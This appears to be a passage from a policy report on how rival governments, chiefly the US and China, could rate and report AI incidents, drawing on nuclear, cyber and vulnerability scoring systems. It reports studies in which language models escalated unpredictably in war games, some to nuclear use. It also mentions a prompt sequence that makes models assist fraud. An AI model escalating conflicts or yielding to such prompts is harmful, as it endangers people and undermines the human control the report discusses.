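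The calculation also assumes that all 300 deployments resemble the next one. If A updated the drones' software after the first 250, only the last 50 are comparable, and the limit rises to about 6%. AI developers update their models far more often than shipyards redesign a hull, so a clean record can become obsolete within months. B's behavior may change too. Three hundred flights in a calm year provide little evidence about a flight during a dispute, when B's captains expect an attack. And if 100 drones flew together on one sunny afternoon, they count as closer to one trial than to 100.

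Near misses can help, but only with further testing. Suppose the software misidentified a ship on 12 of the 300 deployments, a rate of 4%, and an operator caught the mistake every time. With only 12 cases, operators could still have a failure rate as high as about 22%. Multiplying 4% by 22% gives 0.9%, hardly better than the original limit.

A can still use the near misses to choose which safeguard to test. It can stage 300 false identifications in a simulator at little cost and without endangering anyone. If operators catch all of them, their failure rate is probably below 1%, and the estimated limit for a crisis falls to roughly 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Operators may be more alert in a simulator than at the end of a night shift, so A would have to mix the staged errors into ordinary work without telling operators which ones were staged.

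### War games and simulated crises

Navies cannot use this method to test how a foreign government would respond. Sun thinks scenario-based simulations may be more feasible than calculating probabilities, though he warns that nobody can foresee every plausible future.

In a war game, people play the governments and decide what to do as a crisis develops. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues of the RAND Corporation ran one about a confrontation in East Asia for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game can reveal such a danger, but it can't show whether the danger arises in one crisis in two or one in 200. War games take many hours of busy specialists' time, so few teams can repeat one often enough to estimate a frequency.

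Language models can play the same game hundreds of times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models each run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended with countries using nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London found much more nuclear use in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games.

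The 95% figure is a poor estimate of the chance of nuclear war in a real crisis. Nuclear-armed states have confronted each other several times, including over Cuba in 1962 and at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, without using nuclear weapons. The results also depend on the game's rules. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but far more aggressive when there was a deadline.

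In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and they differed from the experts on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. That is a serious defect in a stand-in for the American or Chinese government, because a crisis may depend on who is in charge.

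These studies are better evidence about the models themselves. Military analysts already use chatbots, so it matters whether a model tends to recommend escalation, and an army could test for this before installing a model. It would need to repeat the tests for every new model, and the five models that Rivera and colleagues studied are already long out of date.

### Risk models built from steps

The remaining approach is to break a crisis into steps, as nuclear engineers did with reactor accidents. SaferAI, a French research organisation, did this for cybercrime and other attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). It built nine models, each for a different kind of attack:

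1. The researchers divide the attack into stages, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK.
2. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.
3. Experts estimate how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two tests of hacking ability. The researchers use a Delphi study for this, as well as language models that play the part of experts.
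4. A computer draws values at random from the estimated ranges thousands of times, which gives a range of possible losses instead of one figure.

An invented example shows how the parts combine. Fifty criminal groups try to lock companies out of their own data and demand a ransom.

| | Without AI | With AI | Where the AI figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, all groups | 1,000 | 2,000 | Expert estimate |
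| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% | Expert estimate based on test scores |
| Chance of spreading before anyone notices | 30% | 40% | Expert estimate based on test scores |
| Chance that the victim has no usable backup | 50% | 50% | Survey of companies |
| Successful attacks per year | 15 | 60 | Calculation |
| Yearly loss at $2 million each | $30 million | $120 million | Calculation |

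AI quadruples the loss even though no single factor more than doubles. A company can also see which measures would reduce the loss most. For example, using better backups to cut the fourth figure from 50% to 25% would halve the loss with AI, even if the estimated number of attempts is wrong.

Small errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three AI estimates were only a quarter too high, the true figures would be 1,600 attempts, 12% and 32%, and the loss would be $61 million instead of $120 million. The least certain step is the one from a measured test score to an expert's opinion of the chance of success against a real company, whose staff can fight back. The random draws in the fourth step show how the experts' stated uncertainty adds up, but they can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. The model also covers only nine familiar kinds of attack, which somebody had to choose,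 so it leaves out any kind that nobody has thought of.

Even so, this method suits Sun's purpose better than a single score from 1 to 5. Two people who disagree about the total can look for the line where they differ, and new data can replace one estimate at a time.

Less of a military crisis can be measured. In the case of the drone that jammed a ship's radar and caused the ship to hit a ferry, tests can show how often glare misleads the software, exercises can show how often operators catch the mistake, and accident records can help estimate the chance of a collision. These data cover much of what Sisson calls the initiation, action and effect, but hardly any data exist on the response. No one has a record of how B's government reacts when an AI system kills its citizens, and B's own officials may not know how they would react until it happens. A joint rating could therefore mark each number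 as measured or estimated, with the chance of retaliation always marked as estimated.

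## What do working rating standards look like?

Other fields already rate events by combining measurement and judgement. Nuclear regulators in dozens of countries share one scale, the US government scores cyber incidents from 0 to 100, and security teams score thousands of new software flaws every month. People have used these systems long enough to learn where they go wrong.

### The nuclear event scale

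In 1989, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened the experts who designed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Level 0 covers events with no safety significance.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
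| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | A fire disables safety systems at Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Backup generators fail to start at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A safety component fails, but plenty of protection remains |

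Raters apply three criteria and keep the highest result. JAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, a page by Japan's atomic energy agency, describes them:

- *People and the environment* covers radiation doses to people near the event and widespread releases of radioactive material.
- *Radiological barriers and control* covers radiation that escapes its containers but stays inside a major facility.
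- *Defence in depth* covers events that harm nobody but in which safeguards did not work as intended.

Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it is rated level 5 on the international nuclear event scale because much of the reactor core melted. The 1987 accident at Goiânia, Brazil, is also a level 5, although it involved no reactor. An abandoned radiation source killed four people, according to the IAEA leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

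The levels have numerical thresholds. A release counts as level 5 if it is equivalent to hundreds or thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, and as level 7 if it exceeds several tens of thousands. According to the European Nuclear Society, each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. The steps between levels on the AI severity scales are much less regular.

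#### Events that did no harm

On the severity scales for AI, a near miss can get the same rating as a misspelled name. The nuclear scale avoids this through its third criterion. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2008) gives the rules for applying it. In the simplest version, for sites other than working power reactors, raters ask what level the event could have reached if every safeguard had failed, then count the independent safeguards that were left.

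| Safeguards left | Worst case is level 5 to 7 | Worst case is level 3 or 4 | Worst case is level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The American operation against the Chinese ship shows how such a rating could work for AI. If the officials' second look at the false report was the last safeguard and the worst case was a battle between two nuclear powers, the event gets a 3, while a misspelled name gets a 0.

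Deciding what counts as a safeguard is difficult. An American official who also counts a calm boarding party and skilful diplomats would find three safeguards left and rate the event 1. Nuclear engineers can usually identify a physical safeguard, such as a valve or a backup pump, and they know how often it fails. For AI crises, the two governments would have to agree on a list in advance. They might count only tested checks, which would exclude a foreign captain's good sense.

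#### How Fukushima's rating rose

The country where an accident happens rates it. If the facts are unclear or the danger continues, it can publish a temporary rating and change it later, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *INES Scale*. Japan did so after the tsunami of 11 March 2011 hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant:

1. On 12 March, the Japanese regulator rated the accident 4.
2. On 18 March, it raised the rating to 5.
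3. On 12 April, it raised the rating to 7. Two government bodies had estimated the release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, roughly a tenth of Chernobyl's.

Most of that material had escaped in March. Japan raised the rating in April because it had better estimates, but anyone who saw only the number could easily conclude that the plant had just become far more dangerous. The official rating had also lagged behind outside assessments. France's nuclear safety authority was already rating the accident a 6 by 15 March.

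An official reporting an AI incident will know even less than the Japanese regulator did, but a provisional rating is still better than none. When a rating changes, it needs a note explaining why. If the regulator had written "Raised from 5 to 7 because of a new estimate of the March release", people would have known that the plant was not getting worse.

#### How consistent the scale is

According to Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale*, it is difficult to ensure that countries draw the line between the scale's two lowest levels, 0 and 1, in the same place.

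A different problem at the top of the scale is that level 7 has no upper limit. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7 despite the tenfold difference in their radioactive releases. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette compared INES ratings with the cost of about 200 nuclear accidents and incidents. They concluded that Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 for the ratings to match the costs.

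For AI crises, the scale's scope is a bigger limitation than its consistency. The manual restricts it to civilian events and excludes malicious acts. The rating also doesn't show who or what caused an event, so a tsunami and a careless operator can lead to the same rating. INES is therefore a model for rating the harm from technical flaws, and perhaps from careless companies, but it has never been tested on an attack that a government denies.

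INES doesn't measure urgency either. American nuclear plants use a separate set of four emergency classes for that, from "unusual event" to "general emergency". Each plant defines the warning signs in advance as instrument readings and visible events, and operators must choose a class within 15 minutes of seeing them. The INES rating can wait until somebody has assessed the damage.

### The US cyber incident score

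The National Cyber Incident Scoring System helps the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decide which reports its staff should deal with first. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list eight factors, including the character of the attacker. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains that the answer for each factor has a score, each factor has a weight, and the weighted average is a number from 0 to 100. That number determines the report's colour-coded priority.

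Suppose that somebody breaks into the network of a company that runs a power grid. All the weights and scores here are invented:

| Factor | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact (which services have stopped) | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| Potential impact | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| Location of the activity in the network | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| Other sectors that depend on the victim | 10% | 80 | 8 |
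| Observed activity | 10% | 70 | 7 |
| Recoverability | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Information impact (what data the intruder got) | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| Character of the actor | 10% | 0 (not yet known) | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **60** |

A week later, analysts decide that the intruder is a criminal gang, which scores 30, and the total rises to 63. Then intelligence points to a foreign government, which scores 90, and the total rises to 69. If high priority starts at 65, the incident is now high priority, although the damage hasn't changed.

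Scoring the actor's identity may make sense for CISA, because a foreign government is more likely than a gang to come back or to have other targets, so identity is evidence about future harm. But two rival governments, A and B, would argue about the total score when they actually disagreed about the culprit. B's analysts would enter 90 for A's government, while A's analysts would enter 0.

Scoring an unknown actor as zero can also mislead. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* counts a default option as 0 and warns that the score will not be accurate until the user has answered every question. Officials can't do that in the first hours of a crisis, so such a score would be lowest then.

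CISA's own analysts assess the actor behind an incident, its potential impact and the dependence of other sectors, so the agency that reports the incident isn't expected to describe them. The agency reports what it can see, and analysts with access to other cases and intelligence judge the rest. A scale for AI crises should copy this division of work.

There is little public evidence on how well the system works. US-CERT describes the settings in its demo as "notional" and says the real configuration differs, so outsiders can't reproduce a score. CISA doesn't appear to have published a test of whether two analysts give the same incident similar scores. The system also scores one incident at a time and wasn't designed for linked attacks that together create a greater risk. *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting* (2024), an MIT thesis, proposes handling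 these by scoring each affected organisation and then aggregating the scores.

### Two scores for software flaws

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains two scores for software flaws. Experts designed the formulas for one, and a model trained on records of real attacks produces the other. Comparing them is the closest thing to a test of Sun's wish to replace expert judgement with data.

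#### A formula set by experts

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, from 0 to 10. A rater answers questions about the flaw, and each answer stands for a number that FIRST has fixed. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the flawed component, the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

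The score is the sum, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. *C*, *I* and *A* are the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services. *V* is how the attacker reaches the software, *X* is how complex the attack is, *P* is what access rights it needs, and *U* is whether a victim must do something, such as click a link.

A flaw that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a computer scores 9.8, or "critical". Its impact is 5.87, because *C*, *I* and *A* are each 0.56. Its exploitability is 3.89, because *V*, *P* and *U* are each 0.85 and *X* is 0.77. If the rater thinks a victim must first click something, *U* drops to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, or "high". If the rater also thinks the attacker needs local access to the computer, *V* drops to 0.55 and the score to 7.8.

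Raters disagree about these answers. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS professionally. Their ratings of attack vector (*V*), user interaction (*U*) and whether damage spreads beyond the flawed component were inconsistent, even for some of the most common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% rated the severity of the same flaws differently than before. A rating takes about five minutes on average.

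The formula can't correct a wrong answer. Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University complained in 2018 that FIRST had not justified the formula, which does arithmetic on categories that only have an order. In 2023, version 4.0 replaced the formula with a ranking that experts made by comparing groups of similar flaws, so the scores still depend on their judgement. Version 4.0 also lets a software supplier add a colour for urgency, which doesn't change the score. Most of Wunder's participants knew about the system's problems but still found it useful.

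#### A model trained on attacks

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues started from almost the same point as Sun in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019). They complained that companies chose which flaws to fix using "subjective expert opinion", severity scores and incomplete data. Their alternative, EPSS, originally estimated the probability that attackers would use a flaw within a year of its disclosure. It now covers the next 30 days, and FIRST updates the estimates daily.

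EPSS improved as it took in more data. According to *SecScore* (2024), the first version used 16 features of each flaw and the third used 1,477. Its F1 score rose from 0.299 to 0.728 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of attacks caught. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the third version was trained on 6.4 million observed attempts to exploit flaws.

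FIRST has published a comparison of the two scores for October 2023. Of 139,473 flaws, attackers exploited 3,852 within 30 days. A company that could fix only some of them might have followed either of these rules:

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share of all exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% |

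The EPSS rule requires less than a twentieth of the work of the CVSS rule, and nearly two-thirds of its fixes are for flaws that attackers used, compared with about one in 25 under CVSS. But it also misses 1,417 exploited flaws, twice as many as the CVSS rule. Choosing the threshold is therefore still a value judgement, even when the probabilities come from data. A company with a small security team would probably accept the extra misses, but the operator of a nuclear plant might not.

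The comparison is also slightly unfair to CVSS, which was never meant to predict attacks. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS doesn't estimate the damage an attack would do or account for a particular company's defences. The study found large differences in how four systems ranked the same 600 flaws in Microsoft products, though some disagreement is inevitable when one score measures severity and another measures likelihood. The study also says that FIRST doesn't share the data, model or code behind EPSS, so a government would have to trust a rating it couldn't recalculate.

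Many organisations need a decision more than a number. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which users answer questions about severity, exposure and current attacks, and the answers lead directly to a decision. In CISA's version, the decision is one of four instructions, ranging from "track" to "act". An official can see which answer led to the instruction, whereas a score of 69 could come from thousands of combinations of inputs.

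#### Could AI crises supply such data?

EPSS depends on conditions that are unusual outside computer security. Every known flaw has a public identification number, so people can tell when they are describing the same one. Sensors on many networks record attempts to exploit these flaws, whether or not a victim reports them. The outcome is clear within 30 days, and there are thousands of positive cases to learn from each month.

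Attacks on AI models could meet most of these conditions. Suppose researchers discover a sequence of prompts that makes several models help with fraud. AI companies could give it an ID number, count how often users try it, and train a program to predict which weaknesses like it criminals will exploit next month. The companies would have to pool their logs, and frequent model updates would make old records less useful. The data would also cover only attempts that the companies recognise. EPSS has the same limitation, since its sensors can easily miss a spy who uses a flaw once against a single target.

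A program would have no examples of AI-related clashes between states to learn from, so it could achieve a perfect record by always predicting "no clash". Navies could train a program on more frequent events, such as a drone misidentifying a ship, but people would still have to estimate the chance of retaliation. Data would therefore replace some of the expert ratings that bother Sun, but not the ones that matter most for a war.

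### What exists for AI

#### A common form for incidents

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the OECD started with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, kept ten that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 others. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory (title, description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the AI system's role, severity and type of harm), so a complete report can leave out the date and the country.

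The framework's field for the AI system's role comes closest to recording the initiator. A submitter can choose "direct cause", "contributing factor", "human error" and several other options. But one option covers both overreliance and intentional misuse, so a submitter would tick the same box for the analyst who trusted a chatbot about the Chinese ship and for a terrorist who used one to plan an attack. Only the free text would distinguish the two cases. Other fields record who developed or deployed the system, but none records whether somebody was acting for a government.

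The OECD's severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", without numerical thresholds. It defines a disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Twelve deaths on a ferry might meet that definition on a small island but not in Shanghai. An optional field for numbers of deaths and losses helps because readers can use those figures to apply a different scale.

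The framework has already led to other standards. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a data format in March 2026. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), the format has to serve independent collectors of incident reports, government authorities and AI companies.

The details in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) need proofreading. The severity list repeats "incident" and omits "disaster", so anyone reporting a disaster has to type it in. The machine-readable version, as printed, is also missing several commas, so ordinary software would reject it.

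An international standard is still in preparation. The OECD asked the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, to turn its framework into one. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation by Garris, the project's editor, describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. The draft includes near misses in its definition of an incident, but it doesn't cover when to report an incident, who should report it or to whom. Two governments could adopt it and still disagree about whether an event belonged on the incident channel. ISO (2026) published a standard on incident management in May, but it covers systems, services and software in general.

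#### China's grades for AI applications

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, introduced five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A chatbot in one school would presumably rank far below an autopilot in a million cars. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee behind the framework, has been paying more attention to loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

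These levels describe a system's risk before anything happens, so the autopilot keeps its grade whether or not it later causes a crash. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the framework as a technical document that is "exploring risk grading methods".

TC260 released a more detailed draft standard on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing (2026), developers and operators would grade AI applications by the probability and severity of harm, and each application would receive the highest level that applies. The draft thus includes likelihood, which Sun leaves out, but it may also have the faults of risk matrices. It covers harm to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027,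 but the year is probably a misprint for 2026, which would put the deadline exactly 60 days after the release.

#### China's grades for emergencies

Separate rules apply after an incident. TC260 opened a two-week consultation on an emergency guide for generative AI services in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024). TC260 published the final version, *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), in September 2025. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and harmful content. Severity depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society.

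A Chinese official has to be careful with the names of the levels, because "major" can mean two things. In MIIT's plan for data emergencies in industry, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, it is the second highest of four levels and describes harm that has occurred. In the new draft for AI applications, it is the second highest of five and describes harm that might occur. If a message on the incident channel said only "major AI risk", an American reader couldn't tell whether anything had happened.

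None of these documents covers everything that Sun wants to rank:

| Document | Initiator | Urgency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Partly: the AI's role and the organisations involved | No | Yes: severity, type and optional numbers |
| ETSI format | Same as the OECD's | No | Yes, though "disaster" is missing from the list |
| ISO/IEC draft | Probably as in the OECD's, with which it should stay compatible | No field announced | Yes |
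| China's Framework 2.0 | No | No | Only indirectly, through setting, intelligence and scale |
| China's July 2026 draft | No | No | Yes, but as a possibility |
| China's emergency guide | Partly: it separates cyberattacks from other incidents | Not separately | Yes |

These forms and grades omit urgency more consistently than anything else. They mostly serve people who want to learn from incidents or regulate products, and those people can wait. Lawmakers have put urgency into reporting deadlines instead, so it never appears as a rating that one official could send to another.

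### Designing a scale for AI crises

A usable scale would start with anchors that anyone can understand. The nuclear manual runs to about 200 pages because it also includes worked examples, some of them awkward cases. A manual for AI crises would need rules on, for instance, whether a boarding party that turns back counts as a safeguard that held, and how to rate an attack that each side blames on the other. These rules need to be agreed in advance because officials can't settle such questions calmly during a crisis.

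Each early rating should be provisional, with a range and a time for the next update. Any change should be labeled with its reason, either "the event has grown" or "we know more". B might first report the ferry accident as "harm 3, possible range 3 to 4" because some passengers are missing. If rescuers later find them alive, B can narrow the range without seeming to take back its rating.

If a rating had separate entries for cause, harm and urgency, B could revise its view of who jammed the ship's radar without changing the recorded number of deaths or the deadline for a reply. For urgency, governments could copy the nuclear industry's emergency classes and choose triggers that an officer can observe, such as losing contact with more than ten armed drones. Nobody could produce an hour-by-hour estimate of expected losses in time, although it would be a better measure in theory.

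The raters need practice as well as a manual. Wunder's participants were professionals, yet they disagreed about some of the most common flaws. The nuclear scale has designated national officers in almost 80 countries, who meet every two years. A US-China scale might need only a dozen people on each side, but they should regularly rate the same cases separately and then discuss their differences. The entries that cause the most disagreement would show where to improve the manual.

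Before using the scale in a real crisis, both sides should test it on past cases. Few of these would involve AI, but they could include accidental shootdowns, false missile warnings and cyberattacks with disputed origins. Cases from third countries would be less sensitive. Raters should see only what officials knew in the first hour, because people who know how a crisis ended will find it easy to rate. The organisers could then compare the ratings with each other and with what happened next.

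Suppose each side rates 40 cases on a five-level scale, and chance alone would produce agreement on a quarter of them. If they agree on 28, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.60. That is below 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They would need to agree on 31 cases to pass that minimum. They should keep another 40 cases for a second test after revising the manual, since agreement on cases they have already discussed would prove little.

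## Could rival governments agree on a common standard?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but they haven't said publicly which incidents count. Their new channel is therefore the best available test of whether rival governments can agree on a common standard.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Trump and Xi decided in May to restart official talks on AI. The last round had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. CNN's story about the Chinese ship, published two days before, may have encouraged the proposal, as Huxiu suggests, but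 the two governments were already planning to talk.

After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments published nearly identical accounts of the result, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both, the countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and agree to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where Beijing writes "AI". An officer who reads "super intelligence incident" might think only of the most powerful models and overlook software that identifies ships.

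Neither text defines an incident. Bessent has said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This suits a government that knows its system has caused an incident, but it is less clear what the injured side can do. When country A's drone jams the radar of country B's ship, B has no model of its own to report and can only ask what happened. And if criminals use a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, the Americans will know about it before China does.

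It is also unclear which channel would handle the drone case. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed at the same summit to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI channel for the US. Huxiu wrote in late September that nobody on the Chinese side had publicly taken charge of it.

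### What came out of November

The November exchange was supposed to fill in some of the detail. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to China's state broadcaster, described three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people close to the negotiations. The first was a joint standard for classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and as a serious loss of control. The second was which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The third was a broader framework in which more countries have a say. The first topic is close to what Sun had proposed a year earlier.

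In a speech on 10 November, Bessent instead expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes could find no public statement of what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* piece in which Christopher LaRoche points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War and argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

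Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their agreement on military AI in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". An AI's decision to jam a ship's radar for four minutes would fall under the first rule but perhaps not the second, because many officers wouldn't call it a major action. On 28 November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

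There is no sign that the leaders settled the threshold for incidents. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, still listed the next dialogue for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or its results. They may have made progress in private, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

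### What American and Chinese experts propose

Two members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published more specific ideas shortly before the September summit. They warned that if an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, leaders may have only minutes to judge whether the other government attacked them. According to AsiaOne, Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao also wants explicit red lines that prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

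Jiang adds that the two countries need a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise they can use the phrase for very different amounts of autonomy. Bessent's two wordings, both from one interview, show how easily that can happen.

Jiang's other proposal is a military hotline. If one government's AI did something strange, officials could call the other side to say that it was an accident, that nobody had authorised it, or that they were still looking into the cause. The last option is especially useful because an honest government will often not know the cause when it calls.

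Kahl's reply to Sisson goes further towards a common standard. Two rival militaries could separately carry out the agreements he suggests on drone exercises, weapons in routine encounters, testing documents and safety briefings. But his joint taxonomy of failures and incidents matters most, because without it the other agreements could be misunderstood. Suppose country A's commander tells a drone operator to "discourage" country B's ship, and the operator jams its radar. On a call with B, A reports an unauthorised act, because nobody ordered any jamming. B considers the act intentional, because the commander wanted the ship to leave. Both could be honest and still end the call more suspicious.

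### Why AI is harder to regulate than missiles

Outsiders can hardly tell which drones carry AI, and Kahl adds that military AI is also hard to distinguish from civilian AI. The same image-recognition software can sort parcels or select targets. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) compares AI to computers or the internal combustion engine rather than to a discrete technology such as missiles.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control limits are hardest to agree on when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated into both sectors. An inspector who gets close enough to check compliance then also sees much that the inspected country wants to hide.

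Uncertainty about whether AI was involved is a smaller obstacle to sharing incident reports, but it still affects how the two governments should write the rules. If the channel covers only incidents that AI caused, one government can avoid reporting a drone incident by saying that the drone had no AI on board, and the other can't prove otherwise. The other government may also fail to use the channel because it doesn't suspect that AI was involved. A rule that covers any event in which AI *may* have played a part would at least remove the need to settle whether it did before using the channel.

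#### Secrets

Explaining an AI's mistake to a rival can reveal a weakness. If A tells B that evening glare made its drone misidentify a supply ship, B's captains will know how to confuse every drone of that type until A's engineers fix the software. A government that wants to reassure its rival therefore has a good reason to leave out the most convincing part of the explanation.

EconoTimes reports that Chan would start with limited exchanges of technical information that don't reveal sensitive details. The two governments could leave the technical cause out of an urgent notice, because B mainly needs to know that the jamming has stopped and that A didn't order it.

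#### False accidents

B also needs a reason to believe the notice. An attacker can claim an accident too, and if attackers do so as often as honest governments, B learns nothing from the claim.

Let *a* be the probability, before any message arrives, that the event was an accident. Let *h* be the chance that A reports a real accident, and *l* the chance that A falsely reports an accident after an attack. Once B has received a report, the probability of an accident is

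*a* × *h* / (*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *l*).

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the incident was an accident, and expects A to report 90% of real accidents. If A would also falsely report 90% of its attacks as accidents, B's estimate stays at 50% after the report. The estimate rises to 75% if A would lie about 30% of its attacks, and to 90% if it would lie about 10%. Even at 90%, there is still a 10% chance of an attack, so a government that would retaliate above 10%, like the frightened version of B described earlier, would be undecided.

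A notice is more credible when sending it would put a deliberate attacker at a disadvantage. If A has to stop the jamming and recall the drone when it sends the notice, an attacker who wanted the radar off loses most of the benefit. If A sends the notice before B has detected anything, an attacker also gives up surprise. If A reports three accidents in a month and all of them help its navy, B should believe the third report less than the first.

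#### Who decides what is serious

According to Huxiu, the main unresolved dispute is who decides what counts as a "serious national security threat", and whether one side alone can set the threshold for reporting. China insists on reciprocity so that no single government defines the terms.

Each side has reason to worry about the other setting the threshold. Washington could treat a Chinese model that helps people write malicious software as a serious incident, while treating an American model that does the same as an ordinary security problem. Beijing could do the reverse. As a recent example of this kind of suspicion, Xiao notes that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that a Chinese government database has listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude.

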